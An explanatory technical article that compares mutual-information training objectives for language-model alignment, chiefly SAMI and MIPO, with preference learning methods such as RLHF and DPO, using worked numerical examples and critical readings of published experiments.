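# Mutual information objectives in language model alignment, compared with preference learning

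## What do preference learning and mutual information each measure?

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces your uncertainty about another. Aligning a language model means training it further, after it has learned to continue text, so that it also does what people want. The usual method, preference learning, relies on judgements about which of two answers is better. Since 2024, several research groups have instead trained language models on objectives built from mutual information, or have rewritten the usual preference objective in terms of mutual information. Some of these methods need no preference judgements.

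Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) divides training after pretraining into instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method of preference fine-tuning, which Lambert describes as largely about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

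### Preference pairs and rewards

Preference learning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A model produces both responses, and a person or another AI picks the better one, which gives the preference label. The better response is called the chosen response, written $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$.

Most methods turn labels into a training signal with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

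$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves more generally that two reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model. Preference pairs therefore rank answers to the same prompt but don't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

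RLHF has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the labels by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. They then train the language model, $\pi_\theta$, to score well on that reward while staying near a frozen starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

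KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log (p(y)/q(y))]$, the average, over outputs drawn from $p$, of the log of the ratio of their probability under $p$ to their probability under $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally gives a different number. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to. The penalty also keeps the language model from producing only a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

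This objective has an exact solution. Divide it by $\beta$ and write the reward as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$. The reward then merges with the reference probability inside the log ratio, and what remains to minimise is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. The minimum comes when the two match:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

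The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's reward divided by $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives a dull answer with reward 0 80% of the time and a better answer with reward 1 the other 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and its probability rises to 65%. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability is above 99.9%. A response that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

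Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses this solution backwards. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the model that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry only looks at differences between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the trained model in place of the optimal one leaves a loss that needs only log probabilities:

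$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the implicit reward, meaning the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. When training starts from the reference model, $u_\theta$ is zero for every response and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between them, so it can keep falling while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The step is largest on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model or sampling new text during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters,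 where it beat RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### Information shared by two variables

Preference learning starts from somebody's opinion of a response. Mutual information involves no opinion. For a prompt or context $X$ and a response $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right] = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

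where $p(y)$ is the marginal probability of the response, meaning its probability averaged over all contexts. $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the responses, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(y)]$, a measure of how unpredictable they are. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once you know the context. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero only when the two variables are independent. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable when both are discrete, as text is.

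The same formula can also be written as the average KL divergence from $p(y)$ to $p(y\mid x)$. The RLHF penalty is a KL divergence too, but it compares the trained model with the reference model on one prompt, while mutual information compares a model's behaviour on one prompt with the same model's behaviour across all prompts.

Suppose a model sees two equally likely contexts, A and B, and can give two responses, a and b. It gives a in context A 90% of the time and b in context B 90% of the time, and otherwise gives the other response. Overall, each response appears half the time, so the entropy of the response is $H(Y) = \ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Given the context, the remaining entropy is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$ nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats. It would be 0.693 nats if the model always matched the response to the context, and zero if the model ignored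 the context. A model that gave a in context B and b in context A 90% of the time would also score 0.368 nats, because mutual information measures how much the response depends on the context, not whether the response is correct.

Pointwise mutual information, $\log (p(y\mid x)/p(y))$, is the term inside the average for a single response. In the example, a matching response has $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$ nats and a mismatched one has $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.609$ nats. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives the mutual information of 0.368 nats. Mutual information is never negative, even when some of the pointwise values are.

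Conditional mutual information, $I(Y;C\mid X)$, is the information that the response $Y$ and the user's context $C$ share once the prompt $X is known. It is the mutual information between $Y$ and $C$ at each value of $X$, averaged over $X$. Conditioning matters for alignment because contexts and prompts are often correlated. If mathematicians mostly ask about mathematics, a response about mathematics carries information about the user even when it depends only on the prompt. Conditioning on the prompt removes that information and leaves only what the response and the context share beyond it.

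### An early use against generic replies

Pointwise information entered neural dialogue systems well before anyone applied it to alignment. Speech recognition researchers had used "maximum mutual information" as a criterion since the 1980s. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, took it up because the conversation models of the time answered almost everything with "I don't know". That reply is fairly likely after any message, so a system that picks the likeliest reply keeps landing on it. Their remedy was to choose the reply $T$ to a message $S$ that maximises

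$$\log p(T\mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is pointwise mutual information. A reply that is common everywhere loses whatever it gains from being common here.

Li and colleagues trained ordinary models and applied this objective only when choosing replies, partly so that they could adjust $\lambda$ without retraining. Subtracting $\log p(T)$ penalises fluent text along with generic text, so using the formula directly led to ungrammatical replies. They fixed this by applying the penalty only to the first few words. A second version produced a long list of candidate replies in the normal way, then reranked them using the probability of the message given the reply.

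On Twitter conversations, the reranking version raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words generated from 0.107 to 0.270. It also raised BLEU, which measures overlap with replies that people wrote, from 4.31 to 5.22. These gains came from models that are very old by current standards. The method changes only which reply the system selects and leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

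### Why nobody computes it directly for text

You can estimate the mutual information between input and answer directly when answers are short. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) used tasks where the first token identifies the answer, so a single prediction step gives the model's whole distribution over answers. They averaged the distributions over 500 inputs, took the entropy of that average, and subtracted the average entropy of the individual distributions. They used this estimate to choose among 20 prompt templates for each of eight datasets, with no training and no correct answers. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this method closed 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best template's.

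This is not possible for free text, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. A language model can compute the exact probability of a given response to a given prompt, which is the numerator of $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. The denominator is harder to compute because it is the probability of that same response averaged over every prompt or context that might have come up. If there are few enough contexts to list, we can average over them directly. Otherwise, we have to estimate the denominator from samples.

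McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on how much mutual information any method can guarantee from samples. If a method takes $N$ samples, with $N$ at least 50, and returns a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution, that bound will almost always be below $2\ln N + 5$ nats. A thousand samples can therefore certify at most about 19 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. An estimator without such a guarantee, like the one McAllester and Stratos propose, may still come close to the true value, but there is no proof that its estimate is not too high.

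### InfoNCE and its ceiling

Most of the alignment methods start from a bound called InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced it to learn useful features of speech, images and text without labels. Instead of measuring mutual information directly, InfoNCE uses a guessing task. Given a response $y$, the task is to pick out the context $x_1$ that produced it from a set of $K$ contexts, where the other $K-1$ are drawn at random. The easier this is, the more the response depends on its context.

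A scoring function $f(x,y)$, the critic, does the telling. The bound is

$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_1,y)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x_j,y)}}\right]$$

Without the $1/K$, the fraction is the probability that a classifier built on $f$ assigns to the right context. With two candidates, this probability is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. The original argument that the objective is a lower bound on mutual information relied on an approximation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first full proof.

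By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $j$ is the true one is proportional to $p(y\mid x_j)/p(y)$, so the optimal critic is the log of that ratio, which is the pointwise mutual information. Adding any term that depends only on $y$ leaves the critic optimal, because the term cancels when the candidates' scores are normalized. So $\log p(y\mid x)$ alone is an optimal critic, as Poole and colleagues point out, and language models already compute it. The task can also use one context and $K$ candidate responses, as van den Oord and colleagues did. In that version $p(y)$ differs between candidates and no longer cancels, so the critic has to include it.

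The numerator is also one of the $K$ positive terms averaged in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed $K$ and the bound cannot exceed $\log K$. The bound is at most 0.693 nats with two candidates and 6.93 nats with 1,024. Reaching 20 nats would take about 485 million candidates.

InfoNCE can underestimate mutual information even when the true value is below the ceiling. In the example with two contexts, the true value is 0.368 nats, but InfoNCE with the best possible critic gives 0.184 for $K=2$, 0.281 for $K=4$ and 0.363 for $K=64$. With $K=2$, both draws are the same context half the time, and the game then gives no information. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue from this kind of shortfall that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They say it can return no more than 0.83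 with $K=4$ when the true value is 1.386 nats (2 bits). That cap looks too low. Four equally likely contexts that each always produce their own response share exactly 1.386 nats, and the InfoNCE formula gives 0.918 for them with $K=4$. Their broader point still holds, because for any finite $K$ the result is below the true value unless the true value is zero. A published InfoNCE figure is therefore best read as a lower bound.

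### Fitting a bound and raising the information

"Maximising mutual information" can mean two different things, and papers on alignment use the phrase for both.

One is fitting a bound, where the data are fixed and training adjusts the critic to separate true pairings from mismatched ones as well as possible. In the example, the mutual information in the data stays at 0.368 throughout training. A critic that scores everything equally gives an estimate of zero, and a perfect critic gives an estimate that approaches 0.368 as $K$ grows.

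Raising the mutual information means changing the model that produces the responses. If further training makes the model match its context 99% of the time instead of 90%, the mutual information rises from 0.368 to 0.637 nats. Poole and colleagues describe maximising the same bound either over the critic alone or also over the process that generates $y$ from $x$.

Raising mutual information and fitting a bound on it are easy to confuse with language models, because one network can both generate the responses and act as the critic. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) raises the information by training a model on responses it has generated itself, with its own probabilities as the critic. The paper notes that, unlike in typical uses of InfoNCE, training here affects both the samples and the estimate. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues,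 2025) fits a bound, using a fixed set of preference pairs and $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the critic. Training changes the language model, since the critic is built from it, but doesn't change the information in the dataset. The derivation does not show whether the model's own new responses carry more information about anything.

In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) propose MIPO, a method somewhere between preference learning and mutual information maximisation. MIPO trains a model towards responses with high pointwise mutual information, but measures that information under the frozen reference model. They state explicitly that they maximise the reference model's quantity, not that of the model being trained.

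### Which variables

The other thing to check in any of these papers is which two variables share the information. Four pairings have come up so far.

Fränken and colleagues use the mutual information between a written set of principles and the model's response, given the user's query. When this is high, you could tell from a response which principles the model had been told to follow.

Nam and colleagues use the mutual information between the prompt and the response, which is high when responses fit their own prompts and few others. For personalisation, they use the mutual information between the user's context and the response, given the prompt. In their example, a request to explain random variables might come from someone with a doctorate in mathematics or from a seventh grader. A model that gives both the same explanation has a conditional mutual information of zero on that prompt, however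 good the explanation is.

Xiao and colleagues use the mutual information between the preference label and the response, given the prompt. The label is 1 if the response was chosen and 0 if it was rejected. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same pair. This quantity is very different from the others because it measures how well a response's text predicts a judge's verdict on it, so it requires preference labels. It is also small, at most 0.693 nats for a response of any length, because a yes-or-no label can have no more entropy than that.

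## How can a model learn to follow written principles without preference labels?

Fränken and colleagues' method, Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information (SAMI), starts with a pretrained model that has had no instruction or preference tuning. It trains the model to follow a short written list of principles, called a constitution. No one labels which responses are better or writes example answers. The method assumes that a pretrained model already behaves slightly differently when its prompt contains different principles, and that training can amplify the difference. In the notation above, SAMI is designed to increase $I(Y;C\mid X)$, where $C$ is the constitution.

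### Scoring every response under every constitution

A language model, the "principle writer", first writes some principles and an antithesis for each. In the dialogue experiment, the principles were helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the harmlessness principle, a response should suggest alternatives when a request is illegal or harmful. Under its antithesis, a response should answer every request directly, regardless of ethics or law. Each constitution combines one randomly chosen version of each principle, so two principles give four possible constitutions.

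The model being trained then answers each query under several constitutions (two, in all of the training runs). For every response, it computes the response's log probability given the query and each constitution, including those that did not produce the response. This scoring requires no new text, but the number of scores grows with the square of the number of constitutions, so two constitutions need four scores per query and ten would need a hundred.

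Suppose the scores for one query are:

| | Constitution 1 | Constitution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (written under constitution 1) | −20 | −21 |
| Response 2 (written under constitution 2) | −22 | −20 |

In the first row, response 1 is $e$ times more likely under its own constitution than under the other, a log-probability gap of 1. Somebody guessing its origin from these scores would give the right constitution a probability of 0.73. For response 2, the gap is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Guessing without the scores would give 0.5 for both. The InfoNCE bound is the average log improvement over that 0.5. Here it is the average of $\ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ and $\ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.57$, or about 0.47 nats. The maximum for two candidates is 0.69 nats.

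SAMI makes the same comparison down the columns. Under constitution 1, response 1 competes with response 2 and gets a matching probability of 0.88. Under constitution 2, response 2 gets 0.73. The column bound is again 0.47, but only because the two matching entries happen to be equal in this example. The full objective averages both comparisons over $C$ constitutions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac1C\sum_k \pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac1C\sum_k \pi(y_k\mid x,c_j)}\right)\right]$$

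The first term compares constitutions for a fixed response, and the second compares responses for a fixed constitution. Training raises the matching entries relative to the other entries in their row and column.

With two constitutions, the column comparison has the same form as the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. Under constitution 1, response 1 is the chosen response and response 2 is the rejected one, and under constitution 2 they swap. The record of which constitution produced which response replaces the preference label. The row comparison has no counterpart in DPO because it keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt.

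### The assumption in the column term

The row term needs no extra assumption, but the column term compares different texts, whose overall probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ don't cancel. Fränken and colleagues derive it by starting from the reverse question of how likely a constitution is given a response. If constitutions are uniformly random and independent of the query, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(c_j\mid x,y_k) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,c_j)}{p(y_k\mid x)}$$

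They assume that $p(y_k\mid x)$ is the same for all the sampled responses and drop it, which gives the formula they use.

This is a strong assumption for free text. Suppose response 2 is somewhat longer, so that both of its log probabilities are 10 lower, at −32 and −30. Its dependence on the constitution hasn't changed, and neither has the row bound. But under constitution 2 its log probability is now 9 nats below that of response 1, and its matching probability falls from 0.73 to about 0.0001. The column bound drops from 0.47 to −3.8 nats, which is still a valid lower bound but a useless one, and an extra sentence or two is enough to cause this. In training, the column loss would then mostly raise the probability of the longer text, and Fränken and colleagues attribute the growing length of their model's answers to normalisation across responses.

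### Six gradient steps

SAMI runs in three iterations. In the first, the pretrained model answers 256 queries, and a copy of it takes two gradient steps on the results, one per batch of 128. In the second, the newly trained model answers 512 queries from the other half of the dataset. Training then starts again from the original pretrained model and takes four steps. The third iteration repeats this with 768 queries and six steps.

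Because of the restarts, the final model is only six gradient steps from the pretrained one, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. The intermediate models only supply text. Llama 3 70B, which was trained on more varied principles, took 4, 8 and 12 steps.

Training for too long makes the model produce gibberish. Fränken and colleagues kept the model close to its starting point by limiting the number of updates, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF. They also tried a KL penalty, but it made the algorithm more complicated and didn't help in early tests.

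The responses stay fixed within an iteration, so each gradient step only tightens the bound on the mutual information. The mutual information itself rises when the trained model writes new responses, because learning to recognise which constitution a response came from also makes the model more likely to write responses that fit the constitution it is given.

### Dialogue

The first experiment used Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and opening queries from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Fränken and colleagues discarded the dataset's preference labels. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the principles.

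In each comparison, two models answered a query under the constitution that asks for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 picked the response that followed it better. The test used 250 queries from the dataset's helpfulness portion and 250 from its harmlessness portion. After three iterations, the trained model beat the pretrained model on 66% of the helpfulness queries and 77% of the harmlessness queries. It beat Mistral 7B Instruct, the developer's own instruction-tuned version, on 54% and 57%.

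These figures are corrected for length because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Fränken and colleagues split the queries into those where the trained model's response was longer than the pretrained model's and those where it wasn't, computed a win rate for each group, and averaged the two. If the trained model wrote the longer response on 80% of queries and won 80% of those, but won only half of the rest, its raw win rate would be 74% and its corrected one 65%. The correction can make the result less precise, since a small group still counts for half of it.

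The standard error of a win rate near 50% on 250 queries is at least about 3 points. SAMI's win rates against the pretrained model exceed 50% by much more than that. Its 54% against the instruction-tuned model could easily be a tie, and 57% is modest evidence of an advantage. These results are too weak to support Fränken and colleagues' conclusion that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning. Still, matching an instruction-tuned model after six gradient steps and with no example answers is a striking result.

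The reported information values are harder to interpret because Fränken and colleagues give no unit. Before training, the bound across the four dialogue constitutions was 1.27 on helpfulness queries and 1.91 on harmlessness queries. The maximum for four constitutions is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, so 1.91 can't be in nats and is most likely in bits. The starting values would then be 0.88 and 1.32 nats. It would make sense for harmlessness queries to score higher, because a principle about harmful requests makes little difference to how a model answers a harmless question, such as one about pumpkin pie.

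If the unit is bits, the pretrained model started at 96% of the maximum on harmlessness queries, so training could add at most 0.09 bits. The win rate still rose to 77%, which would mean that most of the improvement came from something this measurement barely captures.

In the sample responses, the pretrained model gives instructions when asked how to pick a lock, while the trained model warns that it is illegal in most places and suggests a locksmith. Asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the trained model offers "a detailed and insightful recipe", repeating the constitution's wording for what responses should be, but the recipe itself is much like the pretrained model's. The trained model also refuses to give out an actor's email address because doing so is "not within the scope of my constitution". Such phrases make it very easy to tell which constitution produced a response, but they don't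 necessarily make the response better.

### Summaries with weak and strong principle writers

The second experiment asked whether SAMI depends on a strong model to write the principles. The task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and the principles were conciseness and comprehensiveness. Either Claude Opus or the much weaker Mistral 7B Instruct wrote them. Fränken and colleagues trained both Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, again with GPT-4 as the judge and 250 posts. Fränken and colleagues report these win rates after three iterations:

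| Trained model | Principle writer | Against its own pretrained version | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 62% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The results depended heavily on the starting model and hardly at all on the principle writer. Mistral 7B improved but stayed below its instruction-tuned version with both sets of principles. Mixtral comfortably beat the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, though it was already slightly ahead before any training.

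This comparison had no length correction because conciseness was one of the principles. With Claude's principles, the summaries grew shorter during training, so a judge's bias toward length cannot explain those wins. Some of them may come from the trained model no longer repeating itself, which would win the comparison under any principles. In one published example, the pretrained Mistral 7B repeats the same sentence about a worried man until it runs out of space, while the trained model writes a normal summary.

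The bound started much lower in summarization than in dialogue, at 0.10 for Mistral 7B and 0.19 for Mixtral with the weak writer's principles. The pretrained models' summaries barely depended on whether the constitution specified a short summary or a long one. SAMI requires some dependence, because if responses don't vary with the constitution at all, the pairing of constitution with response is random and there is nothing consistent to learn. Fränken and colleagues list this dependence as a precondition, along with principles varied enough to produce real contrasts.

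### Principles the model had not seen

For the third experiment, Claude Opus wrote twenty summarisation principles and their opposites. The principles ranged from "coherent" and "objective" to Shakespearean English and pirate slang. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on the first fifteen principles and held out the last five. Each constitution combined two principles, in their normal or opposite form.

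The trained model won 60% of comparisons with the pretrained model on the principles from training and 63% on the held-out ones. When the models could first reason about how to apply the principles, the figures were 68% and 67%. Performance did not visibly drop on new principles, and this is good evidence that the model learned something more general than fifteen styles. However, the test was not very demanding, because the task was still summarising Reddit posts and some of the held-out principles (satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic) resembled "humorous" and "skeptical", which were both in the training set.

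### Where the supervision comes from

Before SAMI, *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human preference labels for harms with AI feedback based on written principles. It introduced the term "constitution" for the short list of principles that governs training. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a language model judges which better fits a principle. Those judgements train a reward model, and the rest is ordinary RLHF.

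*RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) also removes the judge. Its method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, writes two versions of each prompt, for example one that describes the assistant's reply as harmless and one that describes it as harmful. The model answers both, and the method automatically labels the answer to the positive prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. A preference model trained on these pairs then guides reinforcement learning.

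Opposite prompts are meant to reduce noise in the labels. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a weak judge chooses between them almost at random. Answers to opposite prompts differ more, so the label is more often right. Yang and colleagues tested RLCD on LLaMA 7B against their own version of AI feedback. When the 7-billion-parameter model also produced the training pairs, GPT-4 preferred RLCD's outputs 85% of the time on both harmlessness and helpfulness.

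With a 30-billion-parameter model producing the pairs, those figures fell to 60% and 48%. The gap also shrank in human ratings, but RLCD never fell behind. Yang and colleagues also tested keeping RLCD's response pairs and having a model relabel them. At 7 billion parameters, relabelling made the results much worse, and GPT-4 preferred the version with automatic labels 86% of the time on harmlessness. At 30 billion, relabelling made little difference on harmlessness, and the relabelled version won 64% of comparisons on story outlines. Small models seem to be better at writing contrasting answers than at judging them. Current models are far better judges than LLaMA 30B, so avoiding the judge is probably less useful now than it was in 2023.

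The automatic labels can also be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that a model may misunderstand the instruction or produce a bad answer by chance, so the positive prompt doesn't guarantee the better response. Its method therefore also scores each response with the contrasting prompts. Consistent with this concern, RLCD's 7-billion-parameter preference model agreed with human harmlessness labels only 52% of the time, and the AI-feedback version only 36%.

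Like RLCD, SAMI labels each response by the prompt that produced it, so both methods mislabel a response that ignored its instructions. But SAMI needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, and it doesn't fix in advance which response is better. RLCD always rewards the harmless answer, whereas SAMI trains the model to follow a harmful constitution as faithfully as a harmless one and leaves the choice to whoever writes the prompt. A model trained with constitutional AI or RLCD doesn't need to see its principles when it responds, but a SAMI model needs its constitution in the prompt.

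SAMI also depends on human judgement, even though it uses no preference labels. People chose helpfulness and harmlessness as the principles. For the dialogue experiment, Fränken and colleagues shortened Claude's principles by hand and removed generated responses that began with "I'm sorry", to keep the model from becoming evasive. The two models that wrote the principles had already been instruction-tuned. With SAMI, people make a few decisions about principles instead of judging thousands of responses, which is much cheaper and easier to inspect.

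### Later tests and extensions

Nam, Li and Jaques used SAMI as a baseline for MIPO. Two other follow-ups, both using small models, tested SAMI on new tasks or built on it.

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) compares SAMI with DPO on tasks from mathematics and coding to roleplay. Govande planned to have the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B generate its own training data, as in the original method, but its responses did not give enough signal. Govande instead used responses from the instruction-tuned version, which brings back some of the supervision that SAMI is supposed to avoid. After supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained model on the responses to the desirable principles, Govande trained one copy with a round of SAMI and another with a round of DPO.

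GPT-4 judged the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. When it judged how well the responses followed the principles, SAMI beat DPO 57.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 58% of the time. When it judged overall quality without seeing the principles, every win rate was between 49% and 51%. Govande calls the results preliminary, and a 57.5% win rate on so few questions is weak evidence. But the pattern fits the objective, since raising the mutual information between constitution and response makes a model follow its constitution more closely but doesn't necessarily make its answers better. Fränken and colleagues asked their judge only about fit with the constitution, so their win rates don't measure general quality either.

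Govande also tried SAMI on grade-school mathematics, where one of the two principles was "think step by step" and its antithesis was to answer concisely. Mistral 7B's accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark rose by 1.1 points with one attempt per problem and by 3.9 points with ten. Supervised fine-tuning on the step-by-step responses raised it by 3.2 and 10.1 points. Govande attributes SAMI's smaller gains to the equal weight it gave the other principle, which was about writing in LaTeX, a typesetting format. SAMI's objective measures only whether the constitution shows in the response, so it does not favour the principle that helps solve the problem.

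In the more ambitious extension, *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation trained Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to reason in line with the broadcaster's editorial policies. They combined SAMI's two-way loss with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group. The main reward was only for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. A smaller reward went to responses that fitted their own principle better than two others, and a penalty limited how far the model's internal representations could drift.

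Seneque and colleagues ran this with two sets of opposing principles. One set mostly negated the editorial policies in similar words. They rewrote the other set to share less wording with the originals and to describe different procedures, after finding that the simple negations gave a weak contrast. The scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, were:

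| Model | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B before this training | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| GRPO with the format reward only | 14.1% | 36.1% |
| GRPO with the format reward and random noise | 18.3% | 33.9% |
| ENIGMA, simple negations | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| ENIGMA, rewritten opposites | 20.5% | 50.2% |

Changing the opposing principles moved the TruthfulQA score by 26 points, which suggests that the choice of contrasts matters at least as much as the loss. The GPQA gains mean less than they seem to, because every model here scores below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. A model can score that low just by giving answers in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise, and this training rewarded well-formed answers. No run removed only the SAMI loss, so the table can't show how much that loss contributed.

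The information measurements don't explain the difference between the two ENIGMA runs either. Each response was compared with three principles, including its own, so the row bound could not exceed $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats. It reached 0.094 nats in the run with rewritten opposites and 0.102 in the run with simple negations, which did far worse on TruthfulQA. Seneque and colleagues suggest that the worse run learned surface correlations, citing a larger gap between its row and column bounds. But their figures show a smaller gap in that run, 0.102 compared with 0.140 in the better one.

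Their advice on wording also conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues, who recommend making the positive and negative prompts as similar as possible so that the answers differ only in the intended attribute. There is a case for both approaches in SAMI. If two constitutions are nearly identical, any response is almost equally likely under each, and the loss provides little training signal. If they differ in many ways, the model can reduce the loss by learning whichever difference is easiest to express, such as tone or vocabulary. Comparing similar and dissimilar wording while holding the meaning of the principles fixed would settle the question, but neither team did this.

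## How does pairing answers to right and wrong prompts train a model?

SAMI needs written principles that are separate from the query, and its loss compares several responses under several constitutions. Nam and colleagues' Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO) needs only a list of prompts and a model that can already answer them. It keeps the DPO loss but builds the preference pairs without anyone judging the responses. For each prompt, the chosen response is the model's own answer, and the rejected response is its answer to a different prompt.

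The headline gains differ between versions of *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026). The March 2026 preprint reported gains of 3–40% on personalisation and 1–18% on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, reports 3–16% on personalisation, with 51% for one small model, and 1–20% on the other tasks. The newer percentages are relative gains in average score, so a rise from 40 to 60 would count as 50%.

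### Building the pairs

Suppose the prompts include "What is the capital of Peru?" and "How long should I boil an egg?" The reference model answers both. For the Peru prompt, its answer about Lima becomes the chosen response and its answer about eggs becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model to raise the probability of the Lima answer relative to the egg answer, given the Peru prompt.

Any working model already gives the egg answer a tiny probability after a question about Peru, but the pair still trains it because the DPO loss measures change from the reference model. Every pair therefore starts with the same loss, however obvious the right answer is. The model can lower that loss only by favouring the matching text more strongly than the reference model did.

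A response is labeled as chosen based only on which prompt produced it, so it may be incorrect. Nam and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO can improve a model even when both responses in a pair are wrong, as long as the chosen one is less wrong.

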